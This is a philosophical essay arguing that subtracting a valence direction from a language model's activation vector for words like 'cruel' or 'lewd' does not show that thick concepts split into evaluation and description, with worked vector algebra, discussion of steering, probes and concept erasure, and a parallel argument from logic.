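# Why splitting activation vectors does not show that thick concepts are separable

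## What are thick concepts, and why look for their parts inside a neural network?

A thick concept both describes and evaluates. Calling a man cruel condemns him and also conveys something about how he treats other people. Generous, courageous, selfish and lewd work the same way. A thin concept, such as good, bad, right or wrong, evaluates with little or no description. Someone told only that an act was bad learns that the speaker disapproves of it, but almost nothing about what happened. Philosophers dispute whether the evaluation and the description in a thick concept are distinct components. Artificial neural networks have recently seemed to offer evidence that they are, because researchers can estimate a "good or bad" direction and subtract it from a network's internal state for a word like "cruel". Something is nearly always left over, and it is easily mistaken for the description.

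The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, he seems to have drawn it from "thick description", a phrase of Gilbert Ryle's that the anthropologist Clifford Geertz had adapted. Ryle's thick descriptions need not evaluate anything. They add intention and purpose to bodily movement, which distinguishes a boy winking at a friend from a boy whose eyelid twitches. Williams used the term for concepts that are both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". Whether "cruel" applies depends on how things are, and when it does apply, that often gives someone a reason to act. R. M. Hare had already distinguished primarily evaluative words from secondarily evaluative ones in *The Language of Morals* (1952), and he later matched them to thin and thick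 terms respectively, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*.

"Cruel" and "lewd" are useful examples because people's attitudes towards them differ so much. Hardly anyone wants to give up the condemnation in "cruel". Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy*, imagines a parent who is asked about a child's teacher and answers, "He is very cruel". The parent has criticised the teacher both as a teacher and as a man, and could not go on to call him a good man without some explanation. It sounds just as odd to call an act cruel and then deny that it was bad in any way. Yet when a historian writes that a monarch was exceptionally cruel, the sentence can read as plain description.

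The word "lewd" normally condemns overt sexual display, but many people reject the sexual morality behind it. They will agree that a dance was an overt sexual display but see nothing wrong with that, so they avoid the word or put it in scare quotes. This makes "lewd" seem the easier of the two to separate into description and evaluation, because its critics seem to know what prudes apply it to and only decline to condemn those things. One dispute is whether these critics could keep applying the word as prudes do, case after case.

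### The dispute over components

Separabilism is the view that the evaluative and descriptive aspects of a thick concept are distinct components that can, at least in principle, be separated. Kirchin (2017), who rejects this view, explains in *Thick Evaluation* that it requires the components to be "independently intelligible" and more primary than the whole they make up. A separabilist about *cruel* must therefore provide an evaluation and some descriptive material that each make sense without that concept.

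Hare held a view of this kind, and so do Simon Blackburn, Michael Smith, Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, and Brent Kyle. They disagree about what the parts are. Hare and Blackburn are non-cognitivists, who think that moral judgements chiefly express attitudes or prescriptions and do not state facts. For them, the evaluative part is something like disapproval. But separabilists need not be non-cognitivists. In *From Thick to Thin* (2009), Elstein and Hurka point out that Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore, who took moral judgements to express beliefs, also analysed thick concepts into thin ones plus description. Kyle builds thick concepts by adding modifiers to thin terms, so that "kind" means roughly "good to someone as an end".

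Separabilism does not require that the descriptive part fix the concept's extension, the set of things to which the concept applies. Some separabilists have assumed that it does, and John McDowell's well-known "disentangling" argument challenges them most. McDowell denies that an outsider with no feel for a community's evaluations could learn to apply its thick words to new cases. Elstein and Hurka agree with him about the important thick concepts but remain separabilists, because on their analyses the description only limits what the concept could apply to, and evaluation determines what it does apply to within those limits.

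Inseparabilism is the view that a thick concept is an irreducible unity, with no separate descriptive and evaluative components. Its defenders include Williams, Putnam, Jonathan Dancy, Debbie Roberts, Kirchin, Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas. Putnam argues that anyone who thinks the concept of cruelty has a descriptive component should be able to state it without using "cruel" or a synonym, and that nobody can. Hare seems to have had "causing deep suffering" in mind, but Putnam objects that surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain and were not normally being cruel. Someone who debauches a young person to keep them from fulfilling a great talent may also be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Putnam adds that "suffering" is itself hardly free of evaluation.

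These are good counterexamples to that phrase, but they are weaker evidence against separabilism in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that a concept may have parts even if we can't state its analysis in any actual language, since English, for example, may lack the words. This is one reason a method that could find the descriptive part without naming it would be attractive.

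Harcourt and Thomas illustrate how a concept might lack such parts by comparing selfish and bad to red and coloured, according to Olson's (2013) review of the collection *Thick Concepts*. Red is a specific way of being coloured, and nobody thinks it consists of being coloured plus some further, colourless ingredient. Olson doubts the parallel because a supervisor can be too generous with her time for it to be good, but an object can hardly be too red to be coloured. Kirchin goes further than Harcourt and Thomas, holding that thick concepts are as wholly evaluative as thin ones, only more specific. He prefers to speak of their evaluative and descriptive "aspects" because he thinks calling them "parts" would already concede too much to the view that they are separable.

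Separabilists also have a moral argument. Blackburn asks us to imagine speakers who use "cute" to praise an infantile, unthreatening manner in women. To criticise them, he argues, we need to point to the manner and say that it does not merit the praise, which we cannot do if the description and the praise are fused. Inseparabilists can answer that a thick concept may entail a rough description without dividing into that description and something else, so the critic still has something to point to. Other philosophers, including Pekka Väyrynen, doubt that evaluation is part of the meaning of words like "lewd" and hold that it comes from how people use them.

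If separabilism is true, thin concepts such as good and bad may be prior to thick ones, and moral theory can start from them without losing anything. If thick concepts are irreducible, thin concepts don't have that priority, and the sharp line between fact and value that many debates about ethics take for granted may not exist.

### Activation vectors and the valence direction

Most of the evidence in this dispute consists of philosophers' judgements about what sounds contradictory or what an outsider could learn. In *Separability and the Effect of Valence*, Willemsen and Reuter instead used data on how people use thick terms in ordinary language, and they describe their study as the first empirical one on the question. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, seem to offer evidence that no survey of speakers can. They use words like "cruel" and "lewd" fluently, and a researcher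 can record a model's internal state while it processes such a word, change that state and observe what text the model produces next.

Researchers already look for moral concepts in this way. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether such concepts form "distinct, functional units" inside a model, and describes measuring their separability. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) fits a separate classifier for each of six moral concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty and authority, and compares the angles between the classifiers. Both studies look at how separate moral concerns are from one another. A model might separate care from fairness without separating the evaluation in "cruel" from the description, so these results do not answer the philosophers' question.

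A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers called the activation vector. The list may have thousands of entries, and one can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Later layers mix in information from the preceding text, so the vector at "cruel" in "the joke was cruel" will differ from the one in "the king was cruel". "The vector for cruel" is therefore shorthand for many vectors, or for an average over them.

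A valence direction is a direction in this space that researchers estimate from contrasts between good and bad examples. There are two common recipes, and *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) sets out both. In the difference of means, one runs a set of positive texts and a set of negative texts through the model, averages the activation vectors in each set, and subtracts one average from the other:

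$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{good}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{bad}}$$

The alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from activation vectors. It gives each entry in the vector a weight, adds up the weighted entries, and adjusts the weights until the total separates the positive texts from the negative ones as well as possible. The final weights form a vector, which serves as the direction. The two methods can give different directions, because the first joins the centres of the two groups of vectors, while the probe is fitted to find the best boundary between them. The paper estimates its directions from just 50 positive and 50 negative samples.

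Both rely on the assumption that a property such as valence corresponds, at least roughly, to a single straight direction. *VISPA* (2026), which steers models towards particular human values, states this assumption openly. It often works well enough, but the resulting direction depends on which examples the researcher uses and how they are processed. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) uses a direction for good news, but cruelty concerns deeds, and a direction for good news may not also be a direction for good deeds. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) averages over whole passages, takes the difference of the means, and then removes any component along ten other directions.

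Kirchin argues that evaluation involves more than being for or against something. In his view, a reader who calls a novel macabre without meaning to praise or blame it is still evaluating it. A review of his book in the journal *Mind*, *Thick Evaluation, by Simon Kirchin*, objects that he does too little to show that such neutral uses are evaluations. But if Kirchin is right, a direction that runs from bad to good captures only some of the evaluation in a concept, and what lies off that direction may be evaluative too.

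Once researchers have found a direction, they can use it to intervene on the network as it runs. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the network's activations. Ablation means subtracting from each activation vector the part that lies along the direction. In a simplified network with only two numbers at each position, the first number might represent valence. If the network's state for some word were (−3, 2), steering by +5 would give (2, 2), and ablation would give (0, 2).

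Steering can have large effects. *Negative Before Positive* reports tests on three small models, using 50 prompts with no emotional content. Adding the good-news direction at a strength of 10 raised the average valence score of the output by 4.43 points in one model, 3.07 in another and 1.13 in the third. Subtracting it at the same strength made the output more negative for between 70% and 84% of the prompts. Other directions work less well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces much of the difference to how cleanly the positive and negative examples separate along the line between their averages. Where the two groups overlap, a vector's position on that line is a poor indicator of how the model interprets the text, and moving the vector along the line is less likely to change the model's behaviour.

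### The tempting argument

Given a valence direction, one can write the vector for "cruel" as the sum of two others. The valence part is the vector's projection onto the valence direction, meaning its component along that line. The remainder is what is left after subtracting the valence part. In the two-number network, the valence part of (−3, 2) is (−3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 2). It is an easy step from this split to separabilism. The argument below is a reconstruction of that step and is not taken from any particular author.

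1. Given a valence direction, every activation vector is the sum of a valence part and a remainder.
2. The state that a network holds when it processes "cruel" is an activation vector.
3. So that state is the sum of a valence part and a remainder.
4. So cruel is an evaluation plus a description.

The argument is appealing because the remainder seems to meet Putnam's challenge to his opponents, which was to say what the descriptive meaning of "cruel" is without using the word or a synonym. The remainder is a definite list of numbers, with no English in it. The valence part seems plausible too, since steering along a well-chosen direction makes a model's output more positive or more negative, much as one would expect if the direction carried evaluation.

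The first three steps are sound, but the fourth goes wrong by treating the remainder as a description. Subtraction always leaves a remainder, but the remainder need not mean anything. Removing the first letter of "cruel" leaves the string "ruel", which nobody would call a component of the concept. Removing the first letter of "bold" leaves "old", which is a word, but we learn that from knowing English, not from deleting letters.

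The fourth step follows from the third only if the remainder is itself a concept that the network can use without the valence part. This condition is the counterpart, for networks, of Kirchin's requirement that the parts be independently intelligible. For lewd, a model without the valence part would still have to be able to distinguish the displays that people call lewd from those they don't, and to reason about them without the condemnation. For cruel, the model would still have to represent whatever distinguishes the cruel man from the surgeon. The algebra is equally compatible with a remainder that later layers cannot use, or with one that still carries some of the condemnation because the valence direction missed it.

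The steering results don't supply the missing premise either. They concern the valence part, and the prompts in *Negative Before Positive* were neutral, so they contained no thick concept whose description could have survived or been lost. But this gap doesn't support inseparabilism, because the missing premise may still be true. It could even be true for lewd but not for cruel.

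## Why can every activation vector be split into valence and a remainder?

The split always works because it is a fact about lists of numbers, and it would hold if the numbers had nothing to do with cruelty or with neural networks. Let $\mathbf{c}$ be the activation vector at "cruel" and $\mathbf{u}$ the valence direction. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a single number, the dot product $\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{u}$. The valence part $\mathbf{p}$ and the remainder $\mathbf{r}$ are then

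$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{u}}{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{u}}\,\mathbf{u}, \qquad \mathbf{r} = \mathbf{c} - \mathbf{p}.$$

Since $\mathbf{r}$ is just $\mathbf{c}$ minus $\mathbf{p}$, the two must add up to $\mathbf{c}$. The only step that could fail is the division, and $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{u}$ is a sum of squares, so it is zero only when every entry of $\mathbf{u}$ is zero. The formula therefore works for any vector and any nonzero direction. The remainder also comes out orthogonal to $\mathbf{u}$, meaning at right angles to it, because

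$$\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{u} - \frac{\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{u}}{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{u}}\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{u}) = 0.$$

If a network has three numbers at each position, c could be (−3, 1, 2) and u could be (1, 1, 0). Then c · u = −3 + 1 + 0 = −2 and u · u = 2, so the multiplier is −2/2 = −1. The valence part is (−1, −1, 0) and the remainder is (−2, 2, 2). Because the multiplier is negative, "cruel" lies towards the bad end of the line.

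The same split works for (0, 1, 1), a direction that stands for nothing. Its dot product with c is 3, and its dot product with itself is 2, so the multiplier is 1.5. The part along this direction is (0, 1.5, 1.5) and the remainder is (−3, −0.5, 0.5). These also add up to c and are at right angles. The vector for "cruel" can be split this way along a randomly chosen direction. If having a remainder showed that cruel has a separate evaluative component, the same reasoning would show that it has a separate component for that random direction.

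A separabilist can fairly reply that researchers don't choose valence directions at random, and that steering along a well-chosen one often works. But that is evidence only about the valence part, and c and u together do not determine the remainder.

### The remainder depends on how one measures angles

The dot product counts every coordinate equally, but the mathematics doesn't require this. If the first coordinate counts three times, the product of c and u is 3 × (−3) + 1 = −8, and the product of u with itself is 3 + 1 = 4, so the multiplier is −2. The valence part becomes (−2, −2, 0) and the remainder (−1, 3, 2), and the two are still at right angles under the new weighting. If instead the second coordinate counts seven times and the others once, the multiplier is 4/8, and the valence part is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which points towards good.

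Mathematicians call a rule of this kind an inner product. If c is not a multiple of u, then for any number k, some inner product makes u and c − ku perpendicular, and so gives k as the multiplier. Depending on the inner product, the remainder c − ku can therefore be any point on the line through c parallel to u.

A linear probe avoids part of this problem because its score for c is a weighted sum of c's entries, which doesn't depend on any measure of angle. But the score is a single number, and getting a remainder requires subtracting a vector. With the weights (1, 1, 0), c scores −2. Subtracting any of (−1, −1, 0), (−2, 0, 0) or (0, −2, 0) brings the score to zero, but each leaves a different remainder. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object, though computers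 store both as lists of the same length. Converting either into the other requires an inner product.

One might hope that the trained network settles the matter. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, shows why it may not. Cain trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, multiplied its hidden vectors by an invertible matrix, and multiplied the weights of the next layer by the inverse. The two changes cancel, so the network's predictions stayed the same. The cosines between pairs of hidden vectors, which measure the angles between them on a scale from −1 to 1, changed by 0.13 on average. About two of each vector's ten nearest neighbours changed as well. (Cain's own figure of 28% compares the changes with the old and new lists combined.)

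This cancellation works only if the next step is linear. Many language models rescale each activation vector by its ordinary length between layers, and one cannot undo an arbitrary stretch after that. A defender of ordinary angles could add that training produces one particular network, and its angles are facts about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this but point out that such facts may hold only for that training run. A researcher should check that the angles recur after retraining the network from a different random start before attributing them to anything more general. Even if they did recur, that would not show that two concepts are independent when their directions are at right angles.

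### Choosing the measure on principle

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, try to choose an inner product that does have this meaning. They study the last step of a language model, which turns a vector $\lambda$ for the text so far into probabilities for the next word. Each word $y$ has a vector $\gamma(y)$, and its probability is proportional to $\exp(\lambda^{\top}\gamma(y))$. Multiplying all the word vectors by an invertible matrix and making the compensating change to the text vectors leaves every probability the same. Training depends only on those probabilities, so it cannot determine the angles between the vectors.

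Park and colleagues therefore bring in an outside principle, that concepts which can vary independently should be orthogonal. They call two concepts "causally separable" if every combination of their values is well defined. English-or-French and male-or-female are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations, but English-or-French and English-or-Russian are not. They call an inner product a "causal inner product" if it makes every causally separable pair orthogonal.

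Finding one directly would require the directions of a huge number of concepts, so they add an assumption. For a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept should be independent of its value on any concept causally separable from it. (Zero correlation is enough for the proof.) This narrows the choice to a family of inner products with one free parameter per dimension, and they have no principle for choosing within the family. They use the simplest member,

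$$\langle \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}\rangle = \mathbf{a}^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\mathbf{b},$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is a table of how the entries of the word vectors vary together. Using it amounts to "whitening", which means stretching the space until the word vectors are spread equally in all directions. They tested it on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, and most pairs came out nearly orthogonal.

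Applying this principle to thick concepts assumes what the philosophers dispute. To require the evaluation in "cruel" to be orthogonal to the description, one would have to know that the two are causally separable, so that there could be a word for exactly the conduct we call cruel, without the condemnation. Putnam denies that there could be such a word. The assumption about random words is also doubtful here. A randomly chosen word that names a way of hurting people is probably negative, so harm and valence are correlated across the vocabulary. One can still use the inner product to split the vector for "cruel", but the remainder will be orthogonal to the valence direction by construction, as it would be under any other inner product, so this orthogonality is not evidence that the evaluation and the description are separable.

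Critics also doubt that near-orthogonality under this measure shows much about what a model has learned. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues apply whitening to words for emotions and find that joy and sadness look nearly orthogonal, though one would expect them to point in opposite directions. They get similar results for nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and for untrained word vectors. The high number of dimensions explains much of this. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and typically differs from zero by about 1/√d, which is under 0.02 in 4,096 dimensions. Whitening brings the word vectors even closer to orthogonal.

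Whitening still seems useful. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes training a network to break word vectors down into interpretable features, but the features made no sense until the researchers whitened the vectors. So the ordinary dot product may well be a poor choice for word vectors, but that doesn't make the causal inner product the right one for separating evaluation from description.

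All three of the original researchers have since moved away from a single fixed measure. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that two vectors should count as close when they lead to similar probabilities for the next word, and that no flat geometry can capture this. The appropriate measure then varies with context. When the likely next words are all male, such as "father" and "uncle", a small step from male towards female hardly changes the probabilities. On this view, the size of a valence part would depend on which words were likely to come next. Both papers deal with the final step of the model, whereas researchers often look for valence in the middle layers.

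### Valence can survive in the remainder

Even after we choose how to measure angles, a remainder orthogonal to one valence direction may still contain valence. Suppose we derive the direction u = (1, 1, 0) from examples of good and bad news, while condemnation of people's deeds lies along (1, 0, 0). The vector c = (−3, 1, 2) has a component of −3 along this second direction. Removing the part of c along u leaves (−2, 2, 2), which still has a component of −2 along the second direction, two-thirds of the original.

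Researchers can remove everything about valence that a linear probe could use. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives an exact condition for doing this and the projection that meets it while changing the vectors as little as possible on average. That projection is generally oblique, meaning that the valence part it removes is not at a right angle to the remainder. Afterwards, no linear probe can predict valence better than one that gives the same answer every time.

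Classifiers that combine the entries in other ways may still succeed, as a small invented example shows:

| Word | Giving (1) or taking (−1) | A lot (1) or a little (−1) | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| generous | 1 | 1 | good |
| stingy | 1 | −1 | bad |
| greedy | −1 | 1 | bad |
| undemanding | −1 | −1 | good |

The good words average (0, 0) and so do the bad ones, so the difference of means is zero, and no weighted sum of the two numbers separates the groups. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every good word and −1 for every bad one. A linear probe fitted to the giving words alone also separates the good ones from the bad ones perfectly.

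Both kinds of leak occur in real networks. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that nonlinear probes can still recover an attribute after its directions are projected out. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports that low leakage overall did not generally mean low leakage within each class of input, when each class was tested with its own linear probe. For thick concepts, this means checking for valence among words on the same subject, such as giving or sex, as well as across the whole vocabulary.

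However, a successful probe would not prove that the remainder is still evaluative, because a probe may be able to predict valence from description alone. Both numbers in the table are descriptive, and a classifier can recover valence from them only because people tend to approve of giving a lot and disapprove of taking a lot. Someone who rejected those attitudes could still use the same two numbers.

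Removing more dimensions makes valence harder to recover, but some of those dimensions may also carry descriptive information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that a concept became steadily harder to recover as fewer dimensions were kept. Removing even a single direction can lose descriptive information. If the direction for causing suffering has a cosine of −0.9 with the valence direction, an ordinary projection that removes valence also removes 81% of the squared length of the suffering direction. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that an oblique map can separate two such overlapping directions exactly, but it must amplify some vectors, and the amplification grows with the overlap. By elementary geometry, the factor is at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ for a cosine of $\rho$, which is about 2.3 at 0.9 and 7 at 0.99. If the two directions are exactly opposite, no linear map can remove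 one and keep the other.

### Does behaviour fix the direction?

If steering worked along only one direction, its effects on a model's output might at least tell us which valence direction to subtract. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that it works along infinitely many. Near a given activation vector, one can approximate the effect of a small push by a matrix J, called the Jacobian, which records how much each output score changes when each entry of the activation vector changes. Adding a steering vector v at strength α changes the scores by about αJv. The null space of J contains the directions that have no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0. For any such v₀,

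$$J(\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{v}_0) = J\mathbf{v} + J\mathbf{v}_0 = J\mathbf{v},$$

and the two steering vectors produce the same output.

Two directions can have the same steering effect but leave different remainders. Suppose the third coordinate in the earlier example has no effect on later layers. Steering along (1, 1, 0) then has the same effect as steering along (1, 1, 1). The first direction leaves the remainder (−2, 2, 2). The second gives "cruel" no valence part, because c · (1, 1, 1) = −3 + 1 + 2 = 0, so the remainder is the whole of c, (−3, 1, 2). The two remainders differ in the first two coordinates, which do affect the output.

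The argument is valid if J has a null space, but a language model has far more output scores than entries in an activation vector, so J need not have one. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction that has no effect in one context may have an effect in another. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the null space indirectly, from how activations vary over 200 prompts. They found between 57 and 139 directions with appreciable variation, in spaces of 2,048 and 4,096 dimensions. But with one vector per prompt, activations from 200 prompts can't vary in more than 199 directions. Moving an activation along a direction in which activations rarely vary might also change the output. They acknowledge that they have not shown that the directions with little variation are the same as those with no effect on the output.

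Venkatesh and Kurapath's main evidence comes from experiments on two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a steering vector as the difference of means over 50 pairs of prompts. They added a random vector orthogonal to it and compared the texts that the original and altered vectors produced on 100 new prompts. They measured the difference with Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores) and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

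These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because each random vector was one unit long and the paper doesn't state the length of the steering vectors. If a steering vector were ten units long, adding one unit at a right angle would turn it by less than six degrees. An appendix has a fairer comparison, which uses orthogonal vectors as long as the steering vector. Adding them moved the models' raw output scores between 54% and 105% as far as steering had, so the outputs were hardly equivalent.

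The paper draws the opposite conclusion because adding an orthogonal vector shifted the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length. But two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so replacing a vector moves the activation about √2 times as far as adding one of equal length. A model equally sensitive in every direction would therefore give a ratio of about 0.71, and all five of Qwen's ratios lie between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's ratios are lower mainly because its steering vectors moved the scores further than random vectors did, which suggests that the direction of the steering vectors mattered.

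A second experiment compared each steering vector with one found by principal component analysis, which picks out the direction of greatest variation. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the texts they produced had similar scores, with Cohen's d below 0.27. The cosine of −0.54 was for sentiment in Llama, where the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions. However, the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so this cosine could as easily have been +0.54. And if one vector made the text more positive, a vector pointing partly the other way should tend to make it less positive, so the similar scores may mean that neither vector changed the sentiment much. The tables contain no comparison of steered with unsteered text that would rule this out, although the paper reports that steering worked and includes graphs of trait scores at different steering strengths.

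The measurements were also coarse. For politeness, truthfulness and agreeableness, Venkatesh and Kurapath used a general-purpose classifier not trained on those traits, which could easily miss real differences. Some differences still appeared. When they tried 50 orthogonal directions per trait, the mean difference (Cohen's d) for sentiment, the trait closest to valence, was 0.29 in Qwen and 0.27 in Llama, above their own threshold. In another test, truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7. They attribute this to greater variance in the classifier's scores, but Cohen's d divides by the spread, so more variance should normally make it smaller. The experiments therefore leave open how many directions would steer valence equally well. The null-space argument still shows why good steering results alone cannot establish that a researcher has found the only such direction.

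### More concepts than dimensions

Even if we knew the right valence direction and the direction of every other concept, a vector might not have a unique breakdown. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that if a space has more concept directions than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same vector. This is because finding the mixture means solving for more unknowns than there are equations.

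Suppose that in a two-dimensional activation space, (1, 0) is the direction for condemnation, (0, 1) the direction for causing suffering, and (1, 1) the direction for cruelty as an undivided concept. The vector (1, 1) can then be read either as condemnation plus causing suffering or as cruelty alone. A separabilist and an inseparabilist could agree on every number in the network and still disagree about whether the vector combines two concepts or represents one. No inner product can make all three directions mutually orthogonal, because a two-dimensional space has room for only two such directions.

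The hypothesis in the paper's title is about concepts that overlap like this. For each input, Gao and colleagues take the difference between the model's state on an ordinary prompt and its state on the same prompt with an instruction to express some concept, and treat this difference as the axis of a cylinder. A steering vector usually has one part along the axis and a crosswise part at right angles to it. They propose that the crosswise part can help or hinder the concept, depending on where around the axis it points. They tested this by gradually shrinking the crosswise part in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. In the Gemma results they highlight, a larger crosswise part made the concept appear at lower steering strengths but also made the text break down sooner. So a component at right angles to a concept's axis can affect how strongly the concept comes out. This doesn't directly contradict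 Venkatesh and Kurapath, because they added random vectors, whereas Gao and colleagues varied part of the steering vector itself.

The lemma matters less if only a few concepts are active at a time, because preferring short lists of concepts rules out many of the possible mixtures. Yao and colleagues note that such constraints reduce the ambiguity but do not generally eliminate it. For "cruel", preferring the shorter list would also favour the inseparabilist, because cruelty is one item and condemnation plus suffering is two. But this holds only if someone has already listed cruelty as a concept of its own.

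## Is there an equally cheap way to split any concept in logic?

Logic offers a split that needs no vectors at all. Suppose that being cruel entails being bad, so that nothing could be cruel without being bad. Then an act is cruel exactly when it is bad and, if bad, cruel. With C for "cruel" and B for "bad",

$$C \leftrightarrow B \wedge (B \rightarrow C).$$

A cruel act is bad, because "cruel" entails "bad", and it satisfies "if bad, then cruel" because it is cruel. Conversely, an act that is bad and satisfies "if bad, then cruel" must be cruel. "Cruel" is therefore equivalent to the thin evaluation "bad" plus the clause "if bad, then cruel", which is easily mistaken for the description.

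But the clause is not an independent concept. Logicians count "if P, then Q" as false only when P is true and Q is false, so "if bad, then cruel" is true of everything that isn't bad, such as watering the garden or repaying a loan. Among bad acts, it is true only of the cruel ones, and one must already know what cruelty is to pick those out. In 2006 the philosopher David Sanford used the same method to define red as being coloured and either red or not coloured. The definition is correct, but it wouldn't help anyone who didn't already know which things are red.

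The recipe works for any entailment, including ones that nobody would mistake for an analysis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, being a horse entails not being a wombat, yet not being a wombat is no part of what "horse" means. By the recipe, a horse is something that is not a wombat and, if not a wombat, is a horse. A slightly longer version needs no entailment at all. For any B whatever,

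$$C \leftrightarrow (C \vee B) \wedge (C \vee \neg B).$$

An act is cruel exactly when it is either cruel or done on a Tuesday, and it is also either cruel or not done on a Tuesday. Splitting the concept this way is the logical counterpart of projecting the vector for "cruel" onto a random direction.

The shorter recipe depends on "cruel" entailing "bad", and some philosophers doubt that thick terms have such entailments. Eklund (2014), in *Thickness and Evaluation*, discusses Väyrynen's argument about "lewd". It seems acceptable to say that, whether or not a certain show is lewd, it isn't bad in any way that has to do with sexual display. If so, a lewd show need not be bad, and "bad, and if bad then lewd" leaves out lewd shows that aren't bad. The weaker claim that a thick term entails "good in some way" or "bad in some way" doesn't help much. Eklund observes that anything is good for the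 purpose of having a thing of its kind, so by that standard even "chair" might count as evaluative. The entailment is plausible for "cruel", and the rest of the argument assumes it.

### Thirty-two remainders

If we reject "if bad, then cruel" as useless, there are usually far too many other clauses that could replace it. Imagine a world with only ten acts, five of them bad. Two of the bad acts, torturing a prisoner for fun and taunting a widow at her husband's funeral, are cruel. The other three bad acts are stealing a pen, cheating in an exam and padding an expenses claim. The five acts that aren't bad are a life-saving operation without anaesthetic, telling a patient that he is dying, watering the garden, repaying a loan and baking a cake.

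A remainder is any condition that, together with "bad", picks out exactly the two cruel acts. It must be true of those two and false of the other three bad acts. It can be true or false of each of the five acts that aren't bad, because "bad" already excludes them. That leaves 2⁵ = 32 possible remainders, of which these are four:

| Which acts that aren't bad satisfy it | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
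| None | cruel |
| All five | if bad, then cruel |
| The operation and the diagnosis | causes great distress |
| Watering the garden and repaying the loan | no concept that anyone uses |

"Cruel" is the narrowest remainder and "if bad, then cruel" the widest, and every other remainder falls between them. A separabilist would presumably prefer "causes great distress", which is easy to understand without the concept of cruelty. But the extension of "cruel" is no reason to choose it over the other 31. Each further act that isn't bad doubles the number of remainders. Considering imaginary acts doesn't help, since "cruel" is false of every possible act that isn't bad. Someone could therefore know which real and imaginary acts are cruel without knowing whether the descriptive part of "cruel" is true of the surgeon.

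Preferring simple or natural concepts would rule out most of the 32, including the one about gardens and loans. It wouldn't rule out "cruel" itself, which inseparabilists regard as a perfectly natural concept with no simpler parts.

### Subtraction in philosophy

The general worry is older than the debate about thick concepts. In section 621 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it. The remainder might be an intention or an act of will, but we can also ask why we feel sure there must be one before we look for it. Robert Jaeger took up that puzzle in "Action and Subtraction" (1973), starting from an analogy with arithmetic in which "and" is like addition and logical equivalence is like equality.

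The analogy with arithmetic fails because subtraction in logic has many answers. Only one number added to 4 gives 7, so 7 − 4 has a single answer. In logic, "bad and bad" means no more than "bad", so a remainder can include "bad" or leave it out, and combining it with "bad" gives the same result either way.

Even so, some of those answers are informative. If we take being a rectangle away from being a square, "having equal sides" is a good answer to what is left. We can understand it without the concept of a square, and it applies to some shapes that aren't rectangles, such as an equilateral triangle. Philosophers say that square is a species of the genus rectangle. Red doesn't split into coloured and something else in this way. We can't even add a wavelength to coloured to get red, because a surface that looks red by reflecting light of that wavelength is already coloured. Philosophers call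 red a determinate, or more specific form, of the determinable coloured.

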